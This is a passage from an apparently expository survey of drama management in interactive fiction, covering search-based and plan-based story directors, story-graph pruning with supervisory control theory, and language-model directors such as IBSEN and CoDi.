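A complete search finds a strategy with the highest average score, but only if the player model and the scores are right. Even then, that strategy may sometimes produce a terrible story. Suppose one strategy leads to a story worth 0.8 in 95% of playthroughs and one worth 0.1 in the rest, while another always leads to a story worth 0.75. The manager chooses the first because it averages 0.765, although one playthrough in twenty produces the story worth 0.1.

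A single move can guarantee its effect. If the manager removes the safe before the player sees it, she will never find it. But the method doesn't require the manager to make that move, however much the author cares about the result. To guarantee a particular event in every playthrough, an author needs a hard rule or a manager that repairs its plan whenever the player breaks it.

The assumptions are also hard to check. Nelson and colleagues point out that a player who finds a key should soon unlock the door, but the door may be in a dark corner where she never sees it. The plot points don't record this, so the manager predicts an event that doesn't happen. Weyhrauch found that an evaluation function's scores could agree with experts' judgments of quality, but each new story needs its own weights and annotations.

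### Saving the author work

Supporters also argue that the approach lets authors achieve more with less effort, an argument that doesn't depend on a guarantee. *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management* (Chen, Nelson and Mateas, 2009) defines authorial leverage as the power a tool gives an author to create a good interactive experience, relative to how complicated the tool is to use. The paper compares a search-based manager with the usual alternative in games, in which the author writes triggers such as "if the player has the flute and hasn't met the guard, do this".

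Their test game, *EMPath*, is a small dungeon adventure with at most 10 plot points and 32 moves for the manager. They recorded the manager's decisions in 2,500 simulated stories and used a learning program to summarize them as a decision tree, which is equivalent to a set of triggers. A tree with 17 nodes did little better than no manager. The tree that best matched the manager had 70 nodes, which is already a lot to write by hand for such a small game.

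The difference in authoring effort grew with the game. When Chen and colleagues expanded *EMPath* to 18 plot points and 62 moves, including doing nothing, they estimated that an author using triggers would have to make hundreds of edits, while one using the manager would only have to describe the 8 new plot points and 29 new moves with a few labels each and update the map in the player model. In the small version, the best-matching tree still produced more than 6,000 different stories in 50,000 simulated runs.

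This is good evidence that the manager's behavior is hard to copy with triggers, but an author wouldn't necessarily want to copy it. A person writing triggers from scratch might get equally good stories from a simpler set of rules, and Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to try. Their comparison also leaves out the work of choosing the evaluation function's weights and running the game to see what kind of stories they produce.

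## The Automated Story Director: replanning around the player

A plan-based drama manager keeps a complete plan for reaching the author's intended ending and changes the plan when the player breaks it. Unlike the search-based manager in *Anchorhead*, it accepts only stories that include every event the author requires.

R. Michael Young's group at North Carolina State University pioneered the approach in the early 2000s with the Mimesis system. Mark Riedl, a member of the group, later moved to the University of Southern California and worked with Andrew Stern on a successor, the Automated Story Director. It combines Mimesis's planning techniques with characters written in ABL, *Façade*'s programming language. *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training* (Riedl, Stern and colleagues, 2008) describes the Director and two prototypes that use it,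 a text-based *Little Red Riding Hood* and a military training simulation.

### A story as a partially ordered plan

A partially ordered plan is a set of events, called steps, whose order is fixed only where it matters. Each step has preconditions and effects, and two kinds of link connect the steps. A temporal link places one step before another. A causal link joins an effect of one step to the precondition it satisfies in a later step. If no links determine which of two steps comes first, the steps can happen in either order or at the same time.

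In the *Little Red Riding Hood* prototype, the player is the hunter. If everything goes as intended, the Wolf meets Red, learns about her grandmother, and swallows both of them alive. The hunter then kills the Wolf, and Red and her grandmother escape. This simplified version of the plan leaves out the cake that Red is bringing to her grandmother, and some of the preconditions are invented.

| Step | What must be true first | What the step makes true |
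|---|---|---|
| Wolf meets Red | Wolf and Red are alive | Wolf knows about Granny |
| Wolf eats Granny | Wolf and Granny are alive; Wolf knows about Granny | Granny is inside the Wolf |
| Wolf eats Red | Wolf and Red are alive | Red is inside the Wolf |
| Hunter kills Wolf | Wolf is alive | Wolf is dead |
| Red and Granny escape | Both are inside the Wolf; Wolf is dead | Both are free |

One causal link, with the condition "Wolf knows about Granny", connects the meeting to the step where the Wolf eats Granny. Others carry the condition "Wolf is alive" from the opening state to each step that needs it. Killing the Wolf makes that condition false, so temporal links have to place the killing after both meals. The two meals can happen in either order.

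A planner builds a plan like this backward from the ending. It finds a condition that isn't yet linked to a step that brings it about, then either links it to a step already in the plan or adds a new step from a library of possible actions. It repeats this process for the new step's own preconditions. The plan is sound and complete when every precondition has a causal link and no step can undo a condition that a later step still needs.

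While Mimesis generates its first plan automatically, a human author writes the Director's. This plan, called the exemplar narrative, is the story that will happen if the player does everything the author expects. The author also specifies "islands", intermediate states that replacement plans should pass through. *Little Red Riding Hood* has two islands, one in which Red is in somebody's stomach and one in which Granny is. At the end of the story, both are free and Granny has the cake. Without the islands, a planner could reach that ending by having Red deliver the cake without incident.

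### Accommodation and intervention

Mimesis runs on top of a commercial shooting game, *Unreal Tournament*. Young and Riedl, in *Towards an Architecture for Intelligent Control of Narrative in Interactive Virtual Worlds*, describe how it handles the player's actions, a process known as mediation:

1. The player issues a command, and the game passes it to a component called the Mediator before carrying it out.
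2. The Mediator checks whether the action would make false any condition that the rest of the plan depends on.
3. If it wouldn't, the action goes ahead.
4. If it would, Mimesis either lets the action happen and changes the plan, which is accommodation, or makes the action fail, which is intervention.

Accommodation repairs the plan, whereas intervention blocks the player's action. Young and Riedl describe a player who turns the control dial of a nuclear reactor to a setting that would overload it. If the plan needs the reactor intact, the dial can jam for a moment. Accommodation may require only a small change, such as moving a scene to the path the player has taken, but it requires much more replanning if the player destroys the one device that could rescue the main character. Before the story starts, the planner searches for points where such conflicts could arise. It compares the computation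 a new plan would require with the harm that a failed action would do to the player's sense of agency.

That harm may extend beyond the failed action. Fisher, Siler and Ware, in *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*, note that a player who notices one result that contradicts the game's apparent rules may stop relying on any of them. They also describe two later extensions of mediation that make interference harder to notice. In one, the manager predicts the player's actions so it can remove an opportunity before the player tries to take it. In the other, the manager tracks what the player knows and can change anything the player hasn't seen. For instance, it could lock a door if the player didn't know whether the door was locked.

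Fisher and colleagues also gave people the powers of such a manager. Pairs of students played a text game about a stolen crown, one as an adventurer and the other as a game master who controlled the other characters and decided whether attacks succeeded. In 30 usable sessions, the researchers found a strong link between how well structured participants thought the story was and how free they felt to influence it. The study was correlational and involved only 25 students, but it is some evidence that control and freedom need not conflict when the manager is a person.

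### Repairing *Little Red Riding Hood*

The Automated Story Director never makes a player's action fail. Small monitoring programs each watch one fact, such as whether the Wolf is alive, and report when it changes. If the change breaks a causal link in the current plan, the story needs a repair. The planner tries four methods in order:

1. Keep all the remaining steps and find another way to make the missing condition true.
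2. Remove the step that needed the condition and every step that depended on it, but keep the islands, and fill the gap with new steps.
3. Remove the dependent islands as well, and plan toward the same ending.
4. Discard the rest of the plan and start again with a different ending and islands, taken from a list that the author has ranked.

If none of these works, the Director stops managing the story and leaves the characters to act on their own.

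The original tale has too few characters for much replanning, so the designers added a Fairy who can raise the dead and a monster named Grendel who can swallow people whole. Suppose the player kills the Wolf before it has eaten anyone. The simplest repair is for the Fairy to resurrect it. If the player has killed the Fairy too, Grendel can swallow Red and Granny instead, because the islands don't specify who does the eating. If the player also kills Grendel, no character is left who can eat Red and Granny, so the Director has to abandon the islands.

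The timing of the attack also matters. If the Wolf dies after eating Red but before eating Granny, the new plan only has to arrange for Granny to be eaten. If the Wolf has already eaten both, killing it follows the plan. If the player does nothing instead, a time limit eventually runs out and triggers a repair.

Planning can take an unpredictable amount of time, so the Director does it before the game begins. It finds every interval in which the player could break the exemplar narrative and prepares a replacement plan for each. It then does the same for the replacements. This produces a tree of plans, each of which continues the story to an ending. During play, the Director only has to switch between them.

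The Director also has to track changes that didn't matter when they happened. If the player kills the Fairy while the Wolf is healthy, the exemplar narrative can continue because the Fairy has no role in it. If the player later kills the Wolf, the plan in which the Fairy resurrects it is already unusable, so the Director skips it and searches further down the tree for one that still works, such as a plan that uses Grendel.

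Such a tree could go on forever, so the developers limited its depth. In the training simulation they allowed six levels, enough for five repairs in a session, and the tree still contained more than 2,000 plans. On average, the player had nearly three ways to disrupt each plan. The planner used a simple hand-written model of the player to predict which disruptions were most likely, so it could prepare those branches more fully.

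The author doesn't have to write all these branches, only one storyline and a library of possible actions. Riedl and colleagues report that adapting the training system to *Little Red Riding Hood* took three weeks. A programmer with planning experience wrote the action library in a couple of days, and most of the remaining time went into the characters. Although this was a small story in a text-only world, it suggests that planning can save authors from writing branches but not from most of the work of writing characters.

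### What the characters decide for themselves

In Mimesis, the characters carry out the plan's steps directly. The Director instead sends directives to its semi-autonomous characters. Each directive is either a goal, such as getting Red into the Wolf's stomach, or a prohibition.

The characters' goals come from the plan's steps, and their prohibitions come from its causal links. Every causal link from a completed step to an unfinished one carries a condition that the characters must not disturb. Until the Wolf has eaten Granny, for example, no character may kill either of them. The prohibitions change as the story advances, and only the player is free to break them.

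Within these limits, the characters decide how to carry out the Director's instructions. The Wolf can choose whom to eat first. Its famous conversation with Red has several versions, and the state of the world and of the characters determines which one the player sees. The Director requires only that the Wolf eat Red, not that they have the conversation, and it marks the step as complete when the Wolf reports that it has eaten her.

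The characters in the training simulation act more independently. They are merchants with everyday routines, such as opening the store, running errands and cleaning up. When one routine ends, the program picks another at random, favoring those with higher bids, which depend on factors such as the time of day and recent events. For plot events, the characters switch to more tightly written behaviors, which the developers organized into beats, as in *Façade*. This tests layered control better than *Façade* does, because the merchants may be busy with something else when a directive arrives.

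### When a character has other plans

Suppose a merchant named Hassan is sweeping his store when the Director gives him a directive to acquire a bomb. Every behavior lists what it requires, such as a location or an object, which shows whether Hassan can do both at once. If he can't, he may finish sweeping first or stop immediately. The directive takes priority either way, but a character who drops everything for no apparent reason looks broken. Riedl and Stern, in *Believable Agents and Intelligent Story Adaptation for Interactive Storytelling*, therefore give characters short transitions. Hassan might remark that the store is pretty clean and the sweeping can wait until tomorrow.

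Prohibitions cause more trouble. Riedl and Stern's *Failing Believably* gives the example of Saleh, Hassan's bitter rival, who has decided to attack Hassan, picked up a weapon and walked over to him. The Director then forbids any harm to Hassan because a later scene needs him. Saleh has to give up, but the player has already seen him threaten Hassan and will expect an explanation. Saleh could pretend that something more important has come up, or Hassan could plead with him and talk him out of it. Riedl and Stern call this "failing believably".

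Sometimes the believable action would ruin the plot. In a version of the same story, a man named Ali sees Hassan plant the bomb. Ali has good reason to intervene, but the plan requires the bomb to stay armed, so the Director forbids him to disarm it. The more sensible a character's judgment, the harder it may be to explain why he doesn't act on it.

Authors who know the whole plot in advance usually write characters who never do anything that could spoil it. Riedl and Stern argue that this is impossible when a planner generates new plots, because an action that is harmless in one plan may ruin another. (Later researchers computed, before play began, which of the characters' actions to remove.) Such restrictions also apply only to computer-controlled characters, not the player. Riedl and Stern assume that the original plot is ideal and that every change makes it worse, so they accept changes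 only for the player's sake.

A character with some freedom can also find a way to satisfy two directives that seem incompatible. Suppose Hassan has to get the bomb while the player is nearby, but the player must never learn that he has it. He can choose a behavior in which a second character distracts the player while he slips away.

### A training exercise that won't end early

The training simulation, IN-TALE, casts the player as a US Army captain keeping order in a marketplace abroad. Of two merchants there, Hassan acts friendly and Saleh acts hostile, but Hassan is planning an attack. In the exemplar narrative, his bomb is a dud that hurts nobody but throws the market into chaos. The two islands are situations where the trainee can practice a skill. The first is an opportunity to see what the merchants are really like, and the second is the market in chaos.

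A perceptive trainee may arrest Hassan before he plants the bomb. If Hassan has committed no obvious crime, a local magistrate releases him and the plan continues. If the trainee searches him and finds the bomb, the world state records that he is a criminal, and the magistrate can no longer release him. The Director then switches to a plan in which Hassan's accomplice, Ayad, uses the arrest to start a riot. If the trainee instead finds the planted bomb and has it disarmed, Hassan gets another one. The supply of bombs is limited, so the planner eventually has to use a different attack, such as a sniper.

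This persistence makes sense in training, because a trainee who passes the first test still needs to practice restoring order. In a story, it can make the player's success seem pointless, because changing how the chaos starts is much easier than preventing it. Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes found the repeated attempts to plant a bomb absurd, obsessive or frustrating.

Riedl and colleagues trace the problem to the planner, which searches for efficient solutions even though the most efficient solution is often not the best story. The Director also chooses the simplest repair first, on the assumption that it will stay closest to the author's intentions. Most of the plans in the IN-TALE tree therefore differ by only one or two details. The riot is a more interesting development than a second bomb, but in the examples such developments appear mainly when easier repairs have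 failed. To choose the riot because it makes a better story, the planner would need a measure of story quality, and the researchers say that no adequate one existed.

There is little evidence that the system benefited its users. The developers wrote the IN-TALE scenario to test their algorithms, and nobody had assessed whether it or its variations had any educational value. The simulation lets trainees practice but doesn't give them hints or feedback. For *Little Red Riding Hood*, the evidence is anecdotal. Most players were content to watch until it was time for the rescue, while others made a game of killing characters until the Director dropped the goal of having Red and Granny eaten.

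### What a sound plan guarantees

A sound plan guarantees that the story will pass through every island in it and reach its ending, provided that every step happens as described and nothing else undoes a condition the plan needs. When each step is due, its preconditions are true because the opening state or an earlier step made them true and nothing has changed them since.

One assumption of this approach is that the author has described every action completely. If the player could trap the Wolf in a pit, the plan in the table would appear intact because the Wolf would still be alive, but the Wolf couldn't get to Granny's house. The Director would detect the problem only if the author had made the Wolf's freedom a precondition and given the Director a way to monitor it. Similarly, if the plot requires Hassan to trust the player, some program has to check whether he does.

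The game also has to carry out each action as the plan describes it. Young and Riedl's planner treats actions as instantaneous, but the animations in *Unreal Tournament* take time. For each action, Mimesis therefore starts a separate process that monitors the game until the expected effects appear or the action fails.

The characters must be obedient and competent too. If Saleh attacks Hassan despite the prohibition, or the Wolf never finds Red, the plan fails even though it is logically sound. ABL makes obedience easier to ensure because people write the characters' behaviors in advance. This also lets the Director treat most dialogue as a performance detail that doesn't affect the plot. If a language model wrote the Wolf's lines, the Wolf could warn Red to stay away from the cottage, and the warning, like Mara's inventions, would have no place in the plan.

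Even with perfect descriptions and obedient characters, the Director can't guarantee that anyone will eat Red, because it lets the player kill every character who could. Its islands are secure only as long as the tree contains a repair that preserves them. Mimesis can protect them more reliably by blocking the player's attacks. If every dangerous action can be made to fail, no player can break the plan, though the player loses some agency, as usual. But neither system can make an idle hunter kill the Wolf, just as the manager in the tavern couldn't make the player fetch the ledger.

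### Predicting the player and consulting the characters

The Interactive Drama Architecture (IDA), the ghost-story system Magerko proposed, intervenes earlier, before the player has disrupted the story. Its director uses a model of the player to predict actions that would take the story outside the range the writer accepts, and can then direct the characters to prevent them. For example, if it predicted that the hunter was about to shoot the Wolf, it might have Granny call him away to fix her roof.

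Acting early lets the manager be subtler, since a request for help is less conspicuous than a resurrection. But the method depends on accurate prediction. If the model misses a threat, the manager acts too late, and if it predicts a false one, the manager interferes with a player who would have caused no trouble. Riedl and colleagues considered this kind of prediction unsuitable for the Director. IDA predicts when a player will leave a given set of acceptable stories, but the Director changes that set whenever it replans.

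In another approach, the characters consider the story when they choose what to do. *Distributed Drama Management* (Weallans, Louchart and Aylett, 2012) models this on tabletop role-playing, in which people speak as their characters but also think about what would make a good game. Each character's program has a character layer, which lists actions that fit the character's goals and emotions, and an actor layer, which estimates how each action would affect the feelings of the player's character. The game's author specifies which emotions each episode should produce and how strongly, but not the events.

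In one example, Batman and Superman interview a video-game expert who wants to become a superhero. The author wants the interview to be mildly stressful, with a distress level of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Superman has eight possible questions, and his actor layer proposes the three closest to the target. Batman's program then works out how he would respond to each.

| Superman's question | Effect on the applicant | Batman's response | Effect on the applicant |
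|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question about attitude | Distress 3 | Softens the question | Joy 3 |
| Easy question about teamwork | Distress 3 | Makes the question harder | Distress 3 |
| Easy question about background | Distress 3 | Softens the question | Joy 3 |

Each of the three questions would meet the target on its own, but Batman would relieve the tension after two of them, so a central drama manager authorizes the remaining one, about teamwork. Despite the method's name, the characters share only the work of evaluating actions, and none of them can act until the manager approves.

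Unlike the Director, the manager never makes a character do anything it wouldn't have chosen to do. It also rejects unwanted actions before they start, so if Saleh's attack didn't suit the story, he would never pick up the weapon. But the manager can only choose from what the characters propose. If no character has a reason to eat Red, nobody will, even if the author wants it to happen. Weallans and colleagues suggested that a future version could trigger outside events when none of the proposals was suitable.

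The researchers had not yet tested the method with players or authors, and in the interview a program took the player's place. The emotional estimates would be less reliable with a real player because they describe how the author imagined the player's character, and a question that distresses the fictional applicant might amuse the person playing him.

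## Story-graph pruning: removing characters' actions in advance

The Automated Story Director repairs the story after the player disrupts it, so a determined player can use up its repairs. Ware, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Narrative Experience Management as Story Graph Pruning*, tried to prevent the need for repairs. Before the game starts, their program maps the possible stories and removes actions by the computer-controlled characters that would cause trouble later. It doesn't remove any of the player's actions.

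The map is a story graph, in which each node is a world state and each edge is an action that leads from one state to another. The program prunes edges until every character has at most one action in every state. During play, the manager looks up the current state and tells each character to start the action listed there, or to do nothing.

In the test game, the player has to buy medicine for a sick grandmother. The game takes place in a cottage, a market, a bandit's camp and the crossroads between them. A merchant sells the medicine and a sword, a guard watches the market, and the bandit wants coins and the medicine. Characters can walk, buy, take things from a chest, rob, kill, loot the dead, and report the bandit to the guard. The game ends when the player gets home with the medicine or dies.

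Each state records 32 facts, all listed in Ware's *Story Graphs*. Ten of them are beliefs, which can be wrong. At the start, for example, the bandit thinks the player is at the crossroads, so he has a reason to go there and rob the player. If he finds nobody there, he can form a new plan to walk to the market, kill the merchant and take the medicine.

The program may remove a player's action only if the action also needs another character's consent. For example, the player can always walk to the market, but can buy the medicine only if the merchant has a reason to sell it.

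### The pruning rules

The program applies its rules one at a time to the whole graph, in this order:

| Rule | What it removes | Example | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Actions that a character doesn't expect to serve any of its goals | The merchant won't wander off for no reason | 388.3 million |
| Shorter plan | The first step of a longer plan for the same goal | The guard attacks with his own sword instead of first picking up another | 93.6 million |
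| Lazy character | Actions toward a goal that the character expects the player to help achieve | The merchant waits at the market instead of bringing the medicine to the cottage | 58.2 million |
| Unique endings | The action that rules out the most endings, if the character has another | The bandit robs the player instead of killing him | 52.3 million |
| Goal priority | Actions toward a less important goal | The guard kills the bandit before returning to his post | 30.1 million |
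| Cycles | Actions that lead around in a circle, if the character has another | A character stops walking back and forth | 23.2 million |
| Arbitrary choice | All but one of any actions still left to a character | | 20.4 million |
| Dead ends | Characters' actions that make every ending unreachable | | 20.4 million |

The last rule removed only ten states and twelve actions, but those dead ends had survived all the earlier rules. Ware and colleagues note that a harmless-looking state can generally be any number of player actions away from a dead end, so a manager that looks only one or two steps ahead can miss the dead end.

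The order of the rules matters. In a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, Garcia (2019) describes an angry suspect with a knife. If the program protected endings before it considered intentions, the suspect would walk up to a police officer and stand there forever, because stabbing the officer would rule out other endings.

These characters have goals and beliefs, but the program works out what each would want to do and chooses their actions before play begins. They can still respond quickly, because the manager looks up new instructions whenever an action finishes. If the bandit is approaching the player at the crossroads and the player leaves for the market, the manager interrupts the robbery and may send the bandit after the player.

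### Players preferred it to random behavior

Twenty people, mostly computer science students, played the pruned version and a control version at least twice each. Half started with the control, in which one character had a randomly chosen action in 75% of states. Characters acting at random killed the player so often that Ware and colleagues had to guarantee that the simplest way of getting the medicine home was possible. After playing both versions, participants chose which one each statement fitted better.

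| Statement | Chose pruned | Chose random | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The characters felt realistic | 16 | 4 | 0.008 |
| The characters reacted to what they saw and ignored what they didn't see | 13 | 7 | 0.13 |
| The characters tried to accomplish their goals | 18 | 2 | < 0.001 |
| My actions had a significant effect on the story | 16 | 4 | 0.008 |

Both versions let the player take any action that needed only the player's consent, so the difference in perceived agency probably came from how the characters responded. Random behavior was also a harder baseline to beat than it sounds, since several participants invented elaborate explanations for it and said they enjoyed the "plot twists".

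The study doesn't test the protection against dead ends, because the researchers removed dead ends from both versions. It also compares the whole set of rules with chance, so it can't show which rules helped or whether pruning works better than another kind of drama manager.

### Two police training versions

Garcia also used pruning in a one-minute simulation in which a police officer confronts a young man who may have a knife. An added rule favored actions by the suspect that would soon show whether the trainee understood a principle, such as keeping a safe distance. The 21 civilian participants scored higher as they repeated the exercise. Garcia did not compare the manager with another one, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

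*Intelligent De-Escalation Training via Emotion-Inspired Narrative Planning*, by Fisher, Siler and Ware, describes a later prototype that simulates a traffic stop with a driver and a passenger. Its characters act to prevent things they fear as well as to get what they want. Pruning removes implausible actions but no longer has to leave each character with only one. During play, the manager chooses among the remaining actions, steering toward the worst ending that the trainee's decisions have made possible.

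This manager can also postpone decisions about hidden facts. If the trainee arrests the passenger without checking for a restraining order, the manager can decide that the passenger was innocent. It tracks a separate graph for each possible set of hidden facts and drops any graph that contradicts what the trainee has seen.

Fisher and colleagues ran about 64,000 simulated playthroughs with a player who acted at random. They compared their manager with one that chose randomly among the same pruned actions. For each manager, they measured how closely eleven kinds of player decision were related to the quality of the ending. Their manager did better on nine of the eleven, and five of those differences were statistically significant. But with both managers, players who made more bad decisions tended to get better endings, the opposite of what the training should teach. The researchers attribute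 this partly to the random player, whose mistakes often ended the scene before something worse could happen.

### Working backward from a dead witness

Ware, Garcia and colleagues (2023) write in *Multiagent Narrative Experience Management as Story Graph Pruning*, a later version of the original paper, that the full graph makes it possible to ensure that undesirable stories are unreachable. The dead-end rule can't always ensure this. As Ware documents it, the rule removes a character's action if an ending is reachable before the action but not after it. Garcia points out that a player's action can also make a story impossible to finish, and the rule never removes player actions. This was not a problem in the medicine game, whose final graph contained no dead ends, but it could be in another game.

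In an invented example, a witness is waiting in a courthouse office and has to cross the hall to testify in the courtroom. The player can walk between the street and the hall but can't enter the office or the courtroom. The player can kill anyone in the same room. A bailiff can lock the street door while the player is outside, and the door then stays locked until the witness has testified. The author requires that the witness not die before testifying.

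Suppose the player is in the hall and the witness is about to enter. The dead-end rule allows her to go in because she might still reach the courtroom. If the player then shoots her, the story reaches a dead end through an action the manager can't remove.

A stricter test treats the player as a possible opponent. A state is unsafe if the witness is already dead, or if any single player action leads from it to an unsafe state. The program starts with the states that break the author's rule and works backward:

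| Round | Newly unsafe state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The witness is dead | This breaks the rule |
| 1 | The witness and the player are both in the hall | The player can kill her |
| 2 | The witness is in the hall, the player is in the street, and the door is unlocked | The player can walk in |
| 3 | None | The calculation stops |

Five safe states remain. In three, the witness is in the office and the player is in the hall, in the street, or locked out. In the fourth, she is in the hall and the player is locked out, and in the fifth she has testified. The manager now removes every character action that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The witness therefore can't enter the hall while the player is in it, or while the street door is unlocked.

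A manager that checked only for an immediate attack would miss the second restriction, because the hall is empty and looks safe while the player is in the street. The bailiff could try to lock the door once the witness was in the hall, but the player might get there first.

The program also has to check that an ending is still reachable from every safe state. Without the bailiff, for example, the only way to protect the witness would be to keep her in the office forever, and the story would never end. If no ending is reachable from a state, the program marks that state as unsafe too and repeats the backward calculation until nothing changes. The courthouse passes this check because the bailiff can lock the door and let the witness cross. But a player who sits in the hall all day can still keep the story from ending, as in the tavern, because the bailiff can't lock that player out.

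The witness also needs a believable reason to wait, which the calculation doesn't provide. One example is an instruction to stay in the office until the bailiff calls her.

### Controllable and uncontrollable events

Control engineers have a general theory for this kind of problem. In 1987, Ramadge and Wonham studied a supervisor that watches a process and restricts what it can do, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down, which it cannot influence. In the courthouse, the witness's and bailiff's actions are controllable, and the player's are not.

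Let L be the set of all sequences of events that can happen, including unfinished ones. Let K be the sequences that the author allows, where every earlier part of an allowed sequence is also allowed. A supervisor can enforce exactly K, provided K isn't empty, if and only if this condition holds:

If s is in K, u is an uncontrollable event, and s followed by u is in L, then s followed by u is also in K.

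The rule must not allow any position from which an uncontrollable event can break it. The rule "the witness never dies" fails this test when it allows her to enter the hall while the player is there, because the player can then attack her.

Ramadge and Wonham show that when a rule fails, there is always a largest set of allowed sequences that passes. The backward calculation finds this set for the courthouse, so the manager restricts the characters no more than necessary. The set can be empty. If the story opened with the witness and the player together in the hall, no restriction on the characters could guarantee the witness's safety. The author would have to change the opening or let the manager interfere with the player, as in mediation or in the framework for comparing managers in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak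 and colleagues, 2026).

Ramadge and Wonham's example closely resembles the courthouse. A cat and a mouse live in a maze of one-way doors, and the supervisor can close all of them except one that the cat uses. The two animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave its starting room, but once one has left, the supervisor shuts the other in.

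Ware and colleagues don't refer to supervisory control theory, so its connection to story-graph pruning is an analogy. Santoyo-Sanchez, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2010) did apply the theory to games in *Modeling methodology for NPC´s using interpreted Petri Nets and feedback control*, using it to design characters whose interactions don't block one another.

The analogy is also imperfect because Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor only permits or prevents events, while a drama manager tells characters what to do. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can make events happen. It also discusses earlier work on "directed" controllers, which choose at most one controllable event in each state. Ware and colleagues' manager is similar but allows one action per character.

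Choosing a single action can make an ending unreachable. If the program arbitrarily decided that the bailiff should do nothing, the witness would be safe but could never testify. The program therefore has to check for reachable endings after it has made its choices, as it does in Ware and colleagues' procedure.

### What the guarantee costs

For a game, the guarantee depends on four conditions:

1. The story starts in a safe state.
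2. The world state includes every fact that matters to the rule, and the manager always knows the current state.
3. The graph includes every action that could matter, with its correct effects.
4. The game actually prevents the actions that the manager has removed.

The second and third conditions make the graph very large. The medicine game has only four places, four characters and six portable items, but its graph had 388 million states and more than a billion actions after the first rule. The complete graph was too large to generate, so the researchers considered only characters' plans of up to three actions, and they still needed several days on a supercomputer with 1.5 terabytes of memory. The graphs on the University of Kentucky's *Story Graphs* page take up about 77 gigabytes.

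Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten more could turn 388 million states into nearly 400 billion. Fisher and colleagues kept the traffic stop scenario small enough to generate its graph on a desktop computer in about 12 hours.

To save space, Ware and colleagues also left out the history of the story. The state records where everyone is and what they have, but not how they got there, so the manager can't determine which plan a character has already started. Without the goal-priority rule, the guard could set out to kill the bandit, turn back to his post, and set out again, forever. Adding each character's current plan to the state would address such problems directly, but make the graph much larger. If an author's rule depends on a promise the player made earlier, the state also has to record that promise for the guarantee to hold.

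A rule that depends on only a few facts needs a much smaller graph. The courthouse example has eight states because it tracks only two people's locations, the door, and whether the witness has died or testified. An author could protect a few essential events this way and leave the rest of the game out of the calculation, as long as nothing left out could affect those events.

Ramadge and Wonham found that handling rules separately can greatly reduce the computation, but warned that two supervisors that work well alone can block the process when combined. Suppose a second rule prevents the bailiff from locking the street door until the witness has left the office. This rule is harmless by itself, but combined with the first, it leaves the witness and the bailiff each waiting for the other.

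### Actions that nobody listed

The backward calculation covers only the actions in the graph. Suppose the office has a keypad lock, and a large language model plays the witness from a prompt that includes the code. The author assumes that the player can't get in, so none of the eight states has the player in the office. But the player asks for the code through the door, the witness gives it, and the player walks in and kills her.

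Ramadge and Wonham's theorem still holds in this case, but the author has applied it to the wrong set of possible events. Engineers face the same difficulty. Partovi and Lin (2018), in *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete Event Systems*, point out that the standard theory requires a model of the environment, while many real systems operate in uncertain or unpredictable environments. Their method is designed to work whatever the environment does, but it still starts from a formal model of the system's inputs and outputs.

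An author can add "the player learns the code" to the graph as an uncontrollable event. The calculation would then mark the opening state as unsafe, and the author could fix the problem by removing the code from the witness's prompt. This works only for disclosures the author anticipates.

A program that checks the witness's lines before the player hears them could make the disclosure controllable, but only if it catches every way the witness could give away the code. If it misses one in a thousand, the disclosure is rare but still uncontrollable, so the guarantee no longer holds.

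## IBSEN and CoDi: a language model directing other language models

The courthouse graph failed because nobody had listed the sentence in which the witness gives away the code. A manager that can read ordinary prose doesn't need such a list, so several research groups have put one language model in charge of others. They call the manager a director and the characters actors. Later systems build on IBSEN, which Han and colleagues published in 2024. Its director outlines the plot, instructs the actors, and reschedules the plot when a human player joins in, to keep the story moving toward an objective. The story's author states the objectives in plain language, such as "the player learns where the ledger is", and doesn't have to write preconditions or effects.

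Han and colleagues tested IBSEN on a new drama with several actors. They found that it could turn a rough list of objectives into complete and varied scripts while keeping the characters recognizable. This is good evidence that a director can steer actors who cooperate, but weaker evidence that it can steer players who want to do something else.

### From the player's words to Mara's reply

In this invented example of a director at work, the tavern scene has two objectives. First, the player promises to keep Mara's name out of the affair. Then Mara reveals that the ledger is at the mill. In the outline, the player asks about the ledger next.

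1. The player types, "Forget the ledger. Who's the man by the fire?"
2. The program adds this to the transcript and calls the director. The director's prompt contains the scene description, the objectives, the current outline, notes on each character and the conversation so far.
3. The director judges that the player hasn't made the promise yet and that the outline no longer fits. It writes a new one, in which Mara is afraid of the man and therefore asks for the promise.
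4. It chooses Mara as the next speaker and writes her a directive: "Say that he works for the thief. Ask the player to keep your name out of it. Don't mention the mill yet."
5. The program puts the directive into Mara's prompt, together with her profile, her memories and the conversation, and calls the model that plays her.
6. Mara says, "He counts who talks to me. Swear you'll leave my name out of this." The program shows the line to the player and adds it to the transcript.

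On the next turn, the director reads the player's answer and decides whether it amounts to a promise.

Step 3 does the job of the Automated Story Director's planner and can handle questions that no author foresaw. However, the planner accepted a plan only if every precondition had a causal link, while no program checks the new outline here. If the man by the fire died earlier in the evening, the director may still write him into the scene, unless its prompt includes his death and it takes that into account.

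The director can also misjudge whether an objective has been met. It may mistake a hint about the mill for a full disclosure and move on while the player still has no idea where to go, or it may miss a real disclosure and have Mara tell the secret twice. The first mistake can be serious. *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (Wu et al., 2025) describes a system in which the story moves to the next scene once every item in the current scene's chain of plots is complete. The program then condenses the characters' memories of the old scene into a summary.

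Wu and colleagues also use the replanning step for what they call plot-based reflection, in which the agents adjust their reactions to what the player seems to be trying to do. Six annotators with a background in the humanities judged the results. The researchers considered accuracy and empathy essential for judging literature, and they chose people because earlier studies had found language models much less accurate and less empathetic as evaluators.

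### What CoDi adds

*CoDi* (Kim, Yoo and Cheong, 2025) starts from high-level narrative goals and gives the director three more explicit powers. The director can introduce new events, choose which characters take part, and state outcomes outright.

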